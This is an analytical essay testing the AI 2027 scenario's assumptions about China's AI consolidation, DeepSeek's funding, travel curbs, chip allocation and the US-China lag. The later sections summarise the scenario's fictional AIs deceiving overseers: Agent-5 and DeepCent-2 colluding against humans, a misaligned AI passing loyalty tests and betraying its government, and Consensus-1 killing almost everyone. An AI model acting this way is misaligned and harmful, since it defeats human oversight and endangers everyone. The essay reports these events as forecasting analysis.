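If Hannas and colleagues are right, someone who watches only China's language models could miss a serious attempt at AGI. But the attempt has very little computing power by AI 2027's standards. The Wuhan AI Computing Center, which hosts the Institute of Automation's main model, had 400 petaflops in September 2024. An H100 does about one petaflop in the 16-bit arithmetic common in AI training. If the center's figure is for the same arithmetic, the center is equivalent to about 400 H100s, and all of Wuhan's computing centers together would have reached about 30,000 at their projected capacity for 2025. In the scenario, DeepCent has the equivalent of almost 1.5 million H100s in mid-2026. A different approach to AGI might need much less compute, but no one has shown that yet.

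By contrast, two writers think Beijing mainly wants AI to be widely used. One is Arcesati, who wrote *China's next five-year bet on AI* for MERICS, a German research institute that studies China. She expects the Five-Year Plan for 2026–2030 to concentrate on spreading AI through industry and science and on making China self-reliant in chips. The AI Plus plan sets targets of 70% penetration for AI devices, agents and applications by 2027 and 90% by 2030. She reads these targets as signals to officials and companies about where to put their effort.

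Graylin makes the argument more strongly in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*. He is a fellow at the Asia Society and spent decades building technology businesses in China. He compares the two countries to hunters. The United States is chasing a stag, superintelligence, while China catches hares, meaning practical uses in manufacturing, healthcare and poorer countries. He points out that over 100 million people a day use ByteDance's chatbot Doubao. Labs at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai in July gave him a similar account of China's priorities. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026) says that Chinese labs define AGI as AI "smart enough to do human work" and treat it as one long-term goal among several.

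These writers disagree less than it seems about what Beijing is doing. Johnson and Arcesati describe the same AI Plus plan, and Arcesati also thinks the Party sees AI as unlike any other technology. They differ more on how important the frontier half of the strategy is. AI 2027 assumes a leader who believes that AGI is close and that whoever gets it first wins, which is a stronger view than Johnson or Arcesati describes. Graylin thinks the race has no finish line. Johnson shows that AGI is a real goal, but his evidence, which includes milestones as late as 2035, would also fit a government that expects a long contest.

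One way to tell these apart is to see what Beijing will give up for faster progress. The Trump administration agreed to let Nvidia sell its powerful H200 chips to approved customers in China. Chinese labs are short of compute and could have used the chips at once. But the Chinese government made companies ask for approval before buying them, and by spring 2026 the US commerce secretary was suggesting that Nvidia had sold none there. Graylin concludes that China is slowing its own labs.

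American licensing may have held up some of these sales too, but a leader who expected the race to be over by the end of 2027 would surely have told his companies to buy every H200 they could get. A leader planning for 2035 could sensibly accept weaker chips for a few years so that Huawei had customers. Arcesati expects a compromise in which Beijing allows a controlled number of foreign chips for the most advanced work. On this evidence, the real leadership looks more patient than the General Secretary in AI 2027.

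The Politburo could have agreed on an all-out push in June 2026 and easily kept the decision secret. In July, Xi gave his first keynote in the nine-year history of the Shanghai conference and praised open source and AI as a public good, but he would probably have given the same speech even if a secret project were under way. Outsiders can only look for the decision's effects on companies, people and chips.

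### Do the companies have to share their work?

Nobody has reported anything like the "immediate information-sharing mechanism" in AI 2027. The closest real event is a series of meetings between officials and big technology companies about limiting foreign access to China's best models, including unreleased ones. According to Graylin and colleagues, Reuters and the *Financial Times* reported in July 2026 that after these meetings the authorities were considering tighter export controls on advanced models.

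So officials have been asking about models that the companies haven't released, as they would also have to do for a merger. But they were worried about what foreigners might get, and there is no report that they asked the companies to show these models to one another. At the Shanghai conference, lab leaders said they felt no pressure to stop publishing their weights. Graylin suggests that officials hadn't told them yet, disagreed among themselves or were planning a narrower restriction.

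An order to share ideas would also change less than it seems, because the companies already share a lot. Chinese labs usually publish a detailed technical paper with each major release, as Graylin notes, and many also publish the weights. A researcher at Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, needs no help from the state to learn a good deal about how DeepSeek trained a model. An order would add what the companies keep private, such as failed experiments, training data, and closed models like the one behind Doubao.

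This openness makes secret sharing hard to detect. If two Chinese models used the same unusual technique, one company might have learned it in a meeting organized by the state, or might have read the other's paper. The lack of evidence is therefore a weaker reason to reject this claim than the others. One reason to doubt that secret sharing was happening is that in July DeepSeek still intended to keep publishing its weights. A government that made its labs pool their best ideas would probably not let them give the results away to Americans.

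### Have they begun to merge?

The evidence is much better here, and most of it points to competition. In June, Lin's *Forged in a Knife Fight* (2026) described China's domestic AI competition as "brutal". In October, Osawa's *China's AI Model Race Is Just Getting More Crowded* reported that the game studio miHoYo, the phone maker Xiaomi and the delivery company Meituan had started developing large language models from scratch. Osawa compares this to Epic Games, Apple and DoorDash all taking on OpenAI. In AI 2027, companies are handing over their models to a common project by this point in the year.

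The companies also earn money in different ways, so a merger would hurt some more than others. According to Graylin, Z.AI gets over 60% of its revenue from installing models on customers' computers, while MiniMax gets about 70% from selling access to its models abroad. Foreign customers might well leave if MiniMax became part of a Chinese national project. Graylin and colleagues report that central and local governments have been asking startups for shares, and that companies with plans abroad often resist because they could lose foreign customers.

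When Graylin and colleagues say that "consolidation is well advanced", they mean that weak companies are dropping out, not that companies are being merged as in AI 2027. The Shanghai conference had over 100 models on display in 2025 and far fewer in 2026. This fits with Osawa's report, because small startups can run out of money while rich companies like Xiaomi enter the field. The dropouts leave Beijing with fewer companies to merge if it ever decides to.

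Yu (2026), in *China's Approach to AI*, calls the relationship between the state and these companies "managed pluralism", a useful phrase because it leaves room for a powerful state without treating the companies as departments of it. Graylin similarly thinks Chinese labs compete with each other far more than they coordinate, but that the state can direct them when it sees a critical national interest. For example, neither the Chinese nor the American government had much idea of what DeepSeek was doing before January 2025, but the Chinese government has since pushed some leading labs to adapt their models to Chinese chips before releasing them.

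Local politics also works against a merger. *China unfolds AI landscape with diversified local strengths* (闫, 2026), a report from the state news agency Xinhua, describes an AI industry that is "locally tailored but nationally coordinated" and aimed at commercial deployment. According to Graylin and colleagues, the Party rewards regional leaders for jobs, tax revenue, innovation and social stability. If DeepSeek's researchers moved from Hangzhou to a guarded zone in another province, Hangzhou's leaders would lose on the first three. They couldn't veto an order from Xi, but they would have strong reasons to delay it.

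Even the institutes that the state funds to build AGI remain separate. Hannas and colleagues identify two main blocs, one led by the Chinese Academy of Sciences and the other combining BIGAI with Peking and Tsinghua Universities. Both have institutes in the same development zone in Wuhan, and they discussed their work at a joint forum in October 2024. They have no shareholders or competing products, so merging them would be far easier than merging Alibaba with ByteDance. But when Hannas and colleagues published their study in May 2025, Beijing was content to let the two blocs try different routes to AGI.

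### Is DeepSeek turning into DeepCent?

If any real company is becoming the center of a national project, it is DeepSeek. Until 2026 it had no outside investors, and then it raised money twice within a few months:

| | First round, mid-2026 | Second round, autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Amount | About 50 billion yuan | About 105.5 billion yuan |
| Valuation | $52–59 billion | About $92 billion |
| Largest investors | Founder Liang Wenfeng (20 billion yuan), Tencent (10 billion), battery maker CATL (5 billion) | Tencent and CATL (9.6% of the round each), China Mobile and an entity under Citic Securities (7.7% each) |
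| Investors linked to the state | National AI investment fund | China Mobile, China Telecom, the Citic Securities entity |

The figures for the first round come from China Money Network's *DeepSeek Nears $12 Billion Funding Round Supported by Tencent and CATL* (2026). Those for the second come from Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* (2026), which used company registration records but took the amount from earlier press reports. DeepSeek hasn't confirmed the total. The first reports gave a figure of at least $12 billion, but 105.5 billion yuan is closer to $16 billion. The Information's *Behind DeepSeek’s $16 Billion Funding* gives nearly the same figure and reports that the investors include some of China's most powerful state-backed institutions.

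The state owns a small stake in DeepSeek. The investors in the second round hold 17.3% of the company through a joint partnership, so China Mobile's 7.7% of that round amounts to about 1.3% of the company. The Citic entity holds the same share, and China Telecom and the national AI fund also own stakes. The "golden shares" that the state has taken in other technology companies are often only 1%, but they come with special rights. Yicai Global doesn't mention any such rights in DeepSeek's case.

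Outside investors from both rounds would together own only about a quarter of DeepSeek. Jiang (2026), in *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry*, reported after the first round that Liang had kept control by investing so much himself. Liang also told investors repeatedly that he was committed to pursuing AGI. So DeepSeek has the same goal as DeepCent, but Liang had it before the state bought any shares.

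Tencent, whose name seems to be the source of the "Cent" in DeepCent, now owns perhaps 4% of DeepSeek. This stake is weak evidence of a merger like the one in AI 2027. Tencent has given DeepSeek money, whereas a company that joins the project in AI 2027 gives it researchers, weights and chips. Meituan also invested in the second round while training its own models, so it may just want to own part of a competitor that could beat it.

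DeepSeek is also preparing to list its shares in Shanghai, according to China Money Network. A listed company has to tell its investors about its business, which would make it harder for DeepSeek to absorb all its rivals in secret. A listing wouldn't rule out a national role, though, since some companies that matter to China's national security, such as the chipmaker SMIC, are listed. In September 2026 China's internet regulator was investigating DeepSeek and Moonshot over suspected transfers of user queries involving Anthropic's model Claude, according to InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій. Влада Китаю обмежує виїзд із країни фахівцям* (2026), which relayed the report from Gizmodo.

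Graylin and colleagues think DeepSeek is closer to a national champion than these numbers suggest. They call it "partially state-owned" and point out that it has no conventional business model. In their view, investors value it so highly partly because they expect the state to guarantee its long-term success. If Graylin and colleagues are right, Liang will have to listen to Beijing whatever his voting rights are, because the company's valuation depends on the state's goodwill. That would give Beijing power over DeepSeek without bringing Alibaba's or ByteDance's researchers into it.

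### Why restrict researchers' travel?

The travel restrictions are probably the best evidence that Beijing is moving in the direction AI 2027 predicted. In May 2026, Bloomberg Law's *China Expands Travel Curbs to Top AI Talent at Private Firms* reported that some researchers at companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek now needed official approval to go abroad. Government agencies choose who is restricted based on how advanced and strategically important their work is. China had long applied such rules to senior officials and executives of state companies, but these researchers work for private companies.

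The restrictions grew in September. New border rules that took effect on the 15th bar citizens from leaving if the authorities consider them a potential threat to the country's technology security, according to Reuters' *China imposes new travel restrictions on citizens and foreigners* (2026). Two weeks later, Bloomberg reported that the spouses and children of some AI and chip executives also needed permission, even for short trips. *怕都跑去美國？* (黃, 2026), a summary for the Taiwanese news site Newtalk, adds that the requirement isn't a complete ban and may not apply to every restricted researcher's family. Beijing plans to add more people over time.

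In AI 2027, the researchers move into guarded housing beside their datacenter. China's actual AI researchers can't easily leave the country, but they still work at Alibaba or DeepSeek. If Beijing did want a merger later, the travel restrictions would help, because researchers who opposed it couldn't easily move to California. The restrictions would also give officials a list of people to recruit.

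A simpler explanation for the travel restrictions, though, is that officials feared losing technology and talent to the United States. Meta's $2 billion purchase of Manus, a Chinese AI company, increased that fear, according to InternetUA's summary of Bloomberg's September report, and the Chinese government eventually made Meta undo the deal. A government with that fear would restrict travel whether or not it planned a merger. Beijing also didn't use the chance to put Manus into a national lab, at least not openly. Peng (2026), in *DeepSeek Raises $12B+, Manus Lands $500M After Its Meta Split*, reported in October that Manus had raised new money.

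The restrictions could even weaken the Chinese project. Bloomberg warns that ambitious researchers may now leave early in their careers, before they become important enough for anyone to stop them. AI 2027 doesn't discuss how young researchers in China would react to what was happening to their older colleagues.

A small merger could be happening in secret, but one as large as AI 2027 describes would be hard to hide. Chinese engineers worked on the prototype lithography machine under fake names, and a few dozen AI researchers could join a hidden team without attracting much attention. In AI 2027, however, all the best researchers join the collective within a year, and by December 2026 the process would be about half finished. Former colleagues, investors and foreign co-authors would notice if that many well-known people had stopped publishing or changed jobs, and the companies would struggle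 to keep releasing good models without them.

Chinese labs were still releasing models. MiniMax presented M4 on 6 December, and *China's AI shifts to software-hardware synergized iteration* (Chi and Xu, 2026) reported that its founder, Yan Junjie, gave it 50 points out of 100, mainly because of a shortage of computing power. His team had redesigned the system so that only about 0.2% of the data enters the calculations, and he claimed a 55-fold gain in efficiency in two months. A company that had joined a national pool of chips and methods wouldn't have needed to solve this problem by itself. The state may have been diverting chips from MiniMax to another company, but Chinese labs were short of chips long before 2026.

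### Does the state decide who gets the chips?

So far Beijing has done much more to influence which chips companies use than to decide which company gets them. Arcesati writes that the government encourages datacenters to switch from American to Chinese chips, and she cites a Bloomberg report that it plans up to 500 billion yuan in extra subsidies for the semiconductor industry. Together with the approvals for H200s and the pressure on labs to adapt their models, these measures strongly affect every company's choice of supplier.

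Under the policy in AI 2027, nearly all of China's new AI chips go to one project by the end of 2026, leaving very few for Alibaba and ByteDance. No one has reported a quota like this. Officials could use the approvals to impose one by letting DeepSeek buy H200s and refusing everyone else, but the approvals had led to no purchases by spring 2026, so they had not concentrated chips in any one company by then.

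Much of the important compute is also outside China. Graylin and colleagues report that Chinese companies still train their best models largely on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which they use through partners abroad. Beijing could order DeepSeek to share its rented time on those chips with Moonshot, but it couldn't move the chips to a guarded zone. Chinese labs would have to either give up their best hardware or keep their most important work in foreign datacenters, where American pressure could end it.

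China does pool compute, but in a weaker sense than in AI 2027, where chips are taken from many companies and given to one. The Beijing city government's 2023 policy called for combining computing power from several cloud providers and managing it together, as Johnson notes. Wuhan's centers are part of a national computing network that, according to Hannas and colleagues, supports the plan to move data processing from eastern to western China. These programs make it easier for users to find spare capacity and are meant to serve as many users as possible. By September 2024, the Wuhan AI Computing Center alone had about 300 companies as customers.

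The network could still help a future national project, because the state would already know where many of the chips were and have software for assigning work to them. It would probably help more with running models than with training them, since training needs a very large number of chips close together.

Beijing could redirect some chips in secret. Officials could tell Huawei to serve DeepSeek first, and outsiders might learn about it only when other customers complained. A site like the one in AI 2027 would be harder to hide, since Epoch AI could study even Huawei's much smaller site at Horinger from outside.

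### What did Chinese readers and forecasters make of the prediction?

Chinese news sites, forums, bloggers and video makers picked up AI 2027 within days of its publication. Much of the coverage from 4 to 7 April 2025 left out China, DeepCent and the race with the United States, and focused on the technical side of human-level AI. Editors had reason to be cautious, since in the story a Chinese leader changes his mind under pressure and Chinese spies steal an American model. They may also have found the technology more interesting.

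As a result, many Chinese readers encountered AI 2027 as a forecast about AI progress and never saw the part about their own country, including the DeepCent merger. The coverage is therefore weak evidence of whether people who know Chinese politics find the merger plausible.

Forecasters elsewhere doubted from early on that the merger would happen. *Which "AI 2027" predictions will be right by Late 2026?*, a play-money prediction market on Manifold, included the statement "CCP nationalizes AI Research". In October 2025, traders gave this a 13% chance of coming true by the end of 2026. Their estimate had fallen to 9% by February 2026 and was still 9% in March.

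This is a weak signal. Only about 60 people had traded on the whole page, which covered five predictions, and they weren't risking real money. By February the market's creator had explained how to judge several of the other predictions, but not what would count as nationalization. AI 2027 uses the word for state direction of research, without a change of ownership. A trader using that meaning could reasonably give a higher probability than one who imagined the government buying Alibaba, and Manifold combined both opinions into one price.

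The reports of travel restrictions and of state money in DeepSeek also came after March, so the 9% estimate doesn't reflect them. They would justify raising it a little if "nationalizes" meant closer state control, but the new companies that entered in October would justify lowering it if the word meant the merger in AI 2027.

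## What keeps the Chinese project close behind in the story?

The Chinese project keeps up mostly through espionage. In mid-2026 DeepCent is about six months behind OpenBrain, and pooling China's chips isn't enough to close the gap. Chinese spies narrow it by stealing Agent-2 in February 2027 and by passing on OpenBrain's research ideas until August. DeepCent then stays two or three months behind, and American leaders cite that gap when someone asks them to slow down.

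The table shows DeepCent's position at each date for which the AI Futures Project gives one. It also shows each company's AI R&D progress multiplier, which measures how much AI speeds up the company's work on algorithms.

| Date in the story | DeepCent's position | DeepCent's multiplier | OpenBrain's multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2026 | About six months behind | No figure | 1.5 (early 2026) |
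| August 2027 | Two months behind | 10 | 25 |
| September 2027 | Two months behind | No figure | 50 |
| October 2027 | Two months behind | No figure | 70 |
| November 2027, race ending | Three months behind | No figure | No figure |
| December 2027, slowdown ending | Level | No figure | No figure |
| February 2028, slowdown ending | Close behind | 150 | 200 |

In September and October, one argument against pausing Agent-4 is that the Chinese project is only two months behind. The story doesn't explain how OpenBrain measures its lead over a secret project in a guarded zone.

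### What the theft changes

In mid-2026, China's intelligence agencies expect to get only one chance to steal OpenBrain's weights, because OpenBrain would notice the theft and tighten its security. China's leaders can take Agent-1 immediately, or wait for a better model and risk that OpenBrain's security improves too much. They wait and later steal Agent-2, a more useful model. Agent-1 would have sped up Chinese research by nearly 50%, while Agent-2 triples the speed of OpenBrain's algorithmic progress.

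The stolen file contains Agent-2 as it was on one day in February. OpenBrain updates its own copy every day and has Agent-3 by March, so DeepCent soon falls behind again. By August, DeepCent has a multiplier of 10, which OpenBrain reached in June. If DeepCent had still been six months behind, it would have had something like Agent-2 and a multiplier of about 3 in August. By that measure, espionage gains China about four months.

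Besides the stolen weights, China has a spy at OpenBrain who keeps sending algorithmic secrets to Beijing. Before the US catches the spy through wiretaps in August, China learns how Agent-3 is designed and what OpenBrain plans for Agent-4. OpenBrain takes five months, from January to June, to raise its multiplier from 3 to 10. DeepCent does it in six with about half the compute, which would be hard to believe if it were working alone. Once the spy is caught, DeepCent has to train its own models, and the AI Futures Project expects the gap to grow.

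The theft also puts DeepCent ahead of OpenBrain's American competitors. In July 2027 those competitors release models approaching what OpenBrain had in January, so they are about six months behind OpenBrain, as DeepCent was a year earlier. They may have better models they haven't released, but DeepCent is the only competitor OpenBrain's leaders mention when they discuss a pause.

The theft makes U.S. officials more hostile to China and more worried about security. Both countries reposition military forces around Taiwan. By May, anyone who works on OpenBrain's models needs a security clearance. The company also sidelines or fires some employees who sympathize with AI safety, for fear they might become whistleblowers, and so loses some of the people most likely to ask for a pause.

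How much the theft helps China depends on how much an AI like Agent-2 speeds up research. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) predicted that coding would be fully automated about three to five years later than the model behind AI 2027 had predicted, partly because it expected smaller speedups before that point. If the speedups are smaller, a stolen Agent-2 would be less useful to DeepCent's researchers.

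### How far behind is two months?

DeepCent is two months behind if it can do today what OpenBrain could do two months ago. This definition measures the gap in time, so a two-month gap represents more research as research speeds up.

OpenBrain's multiplier rose from 10 to 25 over the two months to August. If it grew at a steady percentage rate, OpenBrain made as much algorithmic progress in that time as it would have made in about 33 months without AI. DeepCent, with its multiplier of 10, would need more than three months to make the same progress. Measured in months of unaided research, DeepCent's lag in August is therefore somewhat smaller than the 50 months, or about four years, that a constant multiplier of 25 would imply.

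In October the lag is still two months, but the gap has more than doubled. DeepCent should now be at 25, where OpenBrain was in August, while OpenBrain is at 70. The same calculation puts the gap at about 87 months, or a little over seven years.

Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) give a more direct estimate for November in *Takeoff Forecast*. They describe a series of milestones and guess how long human researchers would need to get from each to the next. In the race ending, OpenBrain has an AI as skilled as the best human AI researchers in August and a vastly better one in November. Kokotajlo and Lifland think humans alone would need about 19 years for this step. DeepCent is three months behind in November, so it still has the whole step to make.

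The 19-year figure is a very rough guess, with an 80% interval of 2.3 to 380 years. The story also moves faster than its authors' median forecast, which puts superintelligence in April 2028 if an AI automates coding in March 2027. In the race ending, superintelligence arrives in December 2027. If progress were slower, a three-month lag would mean a smaller gap in ability.

Lifland told AXRP that the team's original model of AI timelines handled diminishing returns incorrectly. In that model, if AI doubled the speed of research, progress also doubled, even after researchers had used up the easiest ideas. The takeoff forecast avoids this mistake by estimating how long humans would need from the same starting point. The 50 months above are therefore 50 months of work for people who start with what OpenBrain knew in June, when the remaining discoveries were harder than those of 2024.

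Diminishing returns could also help DeepCent catch up, because a leader that runs out of ideas has to wait for new ones while its competitor is still using the old ones. In September OpenBrain is moving so fast that it is about to reach the limits of Agent-4's design. In the race ending, it gets past those limits by switching to a new design, Agent-5.

In the same interview, Lifland said that a two-month lead over a competitor is very wide during a fast takeoff. But the leader can lose it quickly. If OpenBrain stopped work in October, DeepCent would keep accelerating and could do those seven years of research in about two months, as OpenBrain had just done, or in somewhat longer because it has fewer chips. This is why OpenBrain's leaders can be afraid to pause even when they are far ahead.

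### The decisions that depend on the lag

In September 2027 the safety team wants to stop using Agent-4 and have the older Agent-3 design a system people can understand, even if it is less capable. OpenBrain's leaders are interested, but the evidence against Agent-4 is circumstantial, and they fear that a pause would give China the lead, "and with it, control over the future".

In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain does something close to what the safety team proposed, which gives a rough estimate of how long the plan would delay the company. Its first safer model, Safer-1, has a multiplier of only 20, compared with Agent-4's 70, and OpenBrain doesn't have another model as good as October's Agent-4 until January 2028. The delay is therefore about three months, and OpenBrain has a lead of two. Within the story, its leaders are right about this part. With its old lead of six months, the company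 could have accepted the delay and stayed ahead.

In October the concerned researchers argue to the joint Oversight Committee that years of progress are happening in weeks and that the whole project relies on an AI that may be working against it. Their opponents answer that the evidence is inconclusive and that a slowdown would sacrifice America's lead unless the US sabotaged the Chinese project, which would probably require military strikes, or negotiated a last-minute treaty. The CEO pretends to be neutral and suggests giving Agent-4 more safety training and better monitoring while continuing at almost full speed.

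The committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4 in the race ending and 6–4 to slow down in the other. Switching two votes would change either result, and DeepCent is equally close behind in both. The AI Futures Project says public pressure and the members' own fears of misalignment led to the vote to slow down. DeepCent's small lag is therefore a powerful argument for continuing in the story, but members who accept it can still vote to slow down.

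The next decision comes in November of the race ending, when DeepCent is three months behind. The General Secretary offers large concessions in return for a treaty to pause AI development, because he realizes that a sufficiently advanced American AI could easily overthrow his government and Chinese safety researchers have convinced him that misalignment is a real danger. Most Americans support negotiating. OpenBrain's leaders ask the President why the country should stop when it is winning, and he rejects the offer.

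People at OpenBrain now argue that the lead is large enough to make a pause unnecessary, though a month earlier they had argued that it was too small to risk one. They would probably have opposed a pause whatever the size of the lead.

Negotiations also fail when the two sides are evenly matched. In December of the slowdown ending, China wants both countries to slow down and considers going to war if they don't. Diplomats discuss a pause, a joint research project and an international regulator. But neither government wants to appear to give in, and neither trusts the technical methods for catching cheaters, so they reach no agreement.

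The executives who dismissed a treaty in October also had less reason to do so than they claimed. China had approached American diplomats in August, and in October it joined European leaders in demanding a pause. In a newer scenario, the AI 2027 team recommends a "verified slowdown" between the United States and China, according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

### How the United States buys time

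In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain loses its lead almost immediately. If DeepCent is two months behind in October, its multiplier should be about 25, higher than Safer-1's 20. By December, the AI Futures Project describes the two companies' AIs as similarly capable.

The President responds in November by merging the American projects. He uses the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government direct private industry for national defense, to shut down the AGI projects of the five companies closest behind OpenBrain. The companies have to sell most of their compute to OpenBrain, which raises its share of the world's compute from 20% to 50%. The United States has about 70%, but the rest of its chips are in small clusters, are used for critical work or would be too hard to secure.

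In August, officials had worried that such a plan would be extremely difficult, politically and legally, if the companies' CEOs resisted. The plan works because the CEOs cooperate. They want to keep some of their power, and they have less confidence in OpenBrain's safety record than OpenBrain does. They accept token payments for the compute and don't sue, and in return they join the leadership of the merged project.

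OpenBrain now has five times DeepCent's compute, according to the AI Futures Project, or closer to seven times if DeepCent still gets only three-quarters of China's chips. By December 2027, AIs are doing all the AI research in both countries, so this advantage matters more than it would have a few years earlier, when talented researchers at a company like DeepSeek could make up for a shortage of chips with better ideas.

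OpenBrain regains its lead slowly. In August it had about twice DeepCent's compute and 2.5 times its multiplier. In February 2028 it has five times the compute but only 1.3 times the multiplier, even though American cyberattacks and the threat of them are slowing China by 40%. OpenBrain may be using many of its new chips for safety. The AI Futures Project's list of techniques for this ending includes spending 40% of the compute budget on alignment training, up from 1%. If OpenBrain set aside 40% of all its compute, it would still have 30% of the world's total for everything else, three times DeepCent's share.

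OpenBrain builds a superintelligence, Safer-4, in April 2028, only four months later than in the race ending. Some of its researchers beg for more time to check that Safer-4 is aligned, but the company continues because DeepCent is close behind.

Lifland said on AXRP that the team had tried to write a good ending in which alignment took longer than two or three months to solve, but had trouble making the geopolitics realistic. The hopeful ending therefore depends on luck as well as on the decision to slow down, because OpenBrain has to find a solution in the time it has.

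DeepCent is under the same pressure. In January 2028 it suspects that its AI is misaligned in the way Agent-4 was, but it can't slow down without falling further behind. On the Party's orders, it uses a quick alignment method, which fails, and the goals of its next model, DeepCent-2, give no weight to China's interests.

### The bargain between the two AIs

In both endings, the conflict between the United States and China ends with a deal between an American AI and China's DeepCent-2, which betrays its own government.

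In the race ending, DeepCent-2 is mildly superhuman in early 2028. It recognizes that Agent-5 is quietly gaining power over the Americans, because it would do the same in that position. The two AIs have somewhat different goals, but they agree to support each other against the humans. Agent-5 then convinces the American military that China is using DeepCent's models to build terrifying new weapons, and China's AIs make the same argument in Beijing. Each government fears the other and gives its AIs more control over the military, even though the two sides' AIs are already cooperating.

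In 2029 the two AIs propose a treaty to end the arms race. Both countries replace their AIs with a new one, Consensus-1, which is supposed to care about Americans and Chinese alike. It actually serves the goals of the two AIs that designed it, and it later kills almost everyone.

It's a little surprising that Agent-5 bargains at all. Dean forecasts that OpenBrain's multiplier will average 2,000 in the last quarter of 2027. At that speed, a three-month lag equals 500 years of unaided research, if there is that much left to discover. The AI Futures Project explains only that the two AIs didn't want to fight each other. China still has weapons, factories and a large stock of chips, so DeepCent-2 has something to offer even though it is far behind. The OpenBrain leaders who rejected the pause treaty had expected their lead to give them a bigger advantage.

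In the slowdown ending, Safer-4 is loyal to the Americans and suspects DeepCent-2 is only pretending to be loyal to China. At a summit in June 2028, American diplomats offer tests that would prove it. The Chinese run the tests in their own datacenters, where DeepCent-2 has been in charge of security, and it passes. A month later, DeepCent-2 secretly contacts Safer-4, admits it is misaligned and asks what Safer-4 will offer for its cooperation.

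Safer-4 and the United States are stronger, so the deal gives Safer-4 most of the resources in space and DeepCent-2 the rest. In exchange for a few percent more, DeepCent-2 agrees to let the Americans replace the Chinese government. Safer-4 reports all of this to the White House, while DeepCent-2 tells Beijing only about a public peace treaty that the two AIs have written as a decoy. Around 2030, DeepCent-2 sabotages the Party's attempts to suppress pro-democracy protests, and the government falls.

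In this ending, too, the two AIs design a successor called Consensus-1, but its main purpose is to enforce their deal, because they don't trust each other. Both countries gradually replace their chips with new ones that can run only Consensus-1. The AI Futures Project gives the example of a country that breaks the deal after replacing 30% of its chips. It would have to fight the AIs running on those chips as well as everything the other country has.

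DeepCent-2 can make this bargain on China's behalf because no other Chinese lab in the story has an AI strong enough to object or warn the government. Lifland was less sure what would happen with more AIs. In his AXRP interview, he thought the AIs in a three-company race could probably cooperate if all were misaligned, but that it would depend on how similar their goals were.

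## Would the race survive without a single Chinese lab?

The race would probably survive in a weaker form. If China's chips in AI 2027 stayed with four separate companies, and those companies still got the stolen Agent-2, the best of them would be about four months behind OpenBrain in August 2027 instead of two. American officials could still find that frightening, and the story depends on their belief that China is close.

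The ranking below is this reference's own, since the AI Futures Project doesn't rank its assumptions. It comes from removing one assumption at a time while keeping the others. An assumption is essential if, without it, American leaders would have no strong reason to reject a pause. It is contributory if they would have a weaker reason, and incidental if the plot would need only small changes.

| Assumption removed | What changes in the story | Rank |
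|---|---|---|
| US leaders believe China is close | The main argument against shelving Agent-4 disappears | Essential |
| China steals Agent-2 | DeepCent stays about six months behind, so OpenBrain has time for a pause | Contributory (the strongest) |
| China pools its chips | The lag roughly doubles | Contributory |
| China has about 12% of world compute | With 5%, the lag grows by a month or more | Contributory |
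| The labs merge | Chinese research is slower until AIs take it over | Incidental |
| The project has a guarded zone | DeepCent has to defend several sites | Incidental |
| The merger starts in mid-2026 | DeepCent has fewer chips by August 2027 | Incidental |

### What if nobody pools the chips?

Splitting China's compute equally among four companies would hurt the leading Chinese project more than halving the total would. In August 2027 OpenBrain has 20% of the world's compute and DeepCent has 10%, a ratio of two to one. (The footnotes imply 7.5% for DeepCent, but the round number makes the comparison easier.) If four Chinese companies split the 10% equally, each has 2.5%, and OpenBrain's advantage is eight to one. If China has only 5% but pools all of it, the advantage is four to one.

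A company with stolen weights doesn't have to train the model, and it can run many copies on relatively few chips. OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of Agent-3 on 6% of its compute. A Chinese company with an eighth of OpenBrain's compute could run 25,000 copies of a similar model on 6% of its own, which is still a large research staff. But it would be short of chips to test the copies' ideas and train the next model. Agent-4 takes about three weeks to train on a large part of OpenBrain's cluster. The same run would take six weeks with half the chips, 12 weeks with a quarter and 24 weeks with an eighth.

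A project that copied Agent-2 in February and then did nothing would be six months behind OpenBrain in August, so the theft limits the lag to six months. If OpenBrain's research multiplier grows at a steady percentage rate between the dates in the story, OpenBrain does about 56 months' worth of unaided algorithmic research in that time. By August, DeepCent reaches OpenBrain's June position, which takes about 23 of those 56 months' worth of research.

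How much having fewer chips would slow DeepCent depends on how research speed varies with compute. AI 2027 suggests that speed rises and falls with compute, since DeepCent works at half OpenBrain's pace "mainly due to the compute deficit". The AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* suggests a weaker effect. In its model, multiplying the number of researchers by 1,000 makes progress only 25 times faster, so speed grows with roughly the square root of the workforce. If the same is true of compute, a project with a quarter of the chips would work at about half the speed.

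These two rules give the ranges below. The first row is the story as written.

| China's compute | Leading project's share of world compute | OpenBrain's advantage | Lag in August 2027 | Lag in October 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10%, pooled | 10% | 2 to 1 | 2 months | 2 months |
| 5%, pooled | 5% | 4 to 1 | 3–3.5 months | 3–3.5 months |
| 10%, split among four | 2.5% | 8 to 1 | 3.5–4.5 months | 3.5–5 months |
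| 5%, split among four | 1.25% | 16 to 1 | 4–5 months | 4.5–6.5 months |

The estimates err in China's favor because they assume that every company gets a copy of Agent-2 and the spy's reports, and because they leave out the longer training runs.

The difference matters most in October, when the Oversight Committee votes. In the slowdown ending, switching to safer models sets OpenBrain back about three months, so it loses its two-month lead over DeepCent. At eight to one, OpenBrain could finish the switch and still be two weeks to two months ahead. At four to one, it would be very close. So whether the leaders' argument against a pause is correct depends on whether China pools its chips. They might make that argument either way, since they also reject a pause in November of the race ending, when they think they are winning comfortably.

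### What if the labs stay separate but the chips don't?

If Beijing gave DeepCent the chips but left the other companies' researchers where they are, the loss would depend on how much they would have added. By the square-root rule, merging four equal teams doubles the speed of research. But the AI Futures Project also notes that OpenAI spends six times as much on compute as on labor. If OpenAI divides its money sensibly, labor accounts for about a seventh of the result, and quadrupling the staff adds only about 20%. The project concludes that a Chinese talent advantage of two to four times "barely even registers", which seems too dismissive if its own model of research is right.

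Either way, the advantage wouldn't last long. By June 2027 most of the humans at OpenBrain can't contribute anything useful, and DeepCent reaches the same stage two months later. The merged researchers have about a year in which to make a difference, and for most of it they are still merging. In mid-2026, with the companies already sharing ideas, China is falling behind on algorithms because its models are weaker. (The endings would need more rewriting, since several Chinese AIs would have to take part in the final bargain.)

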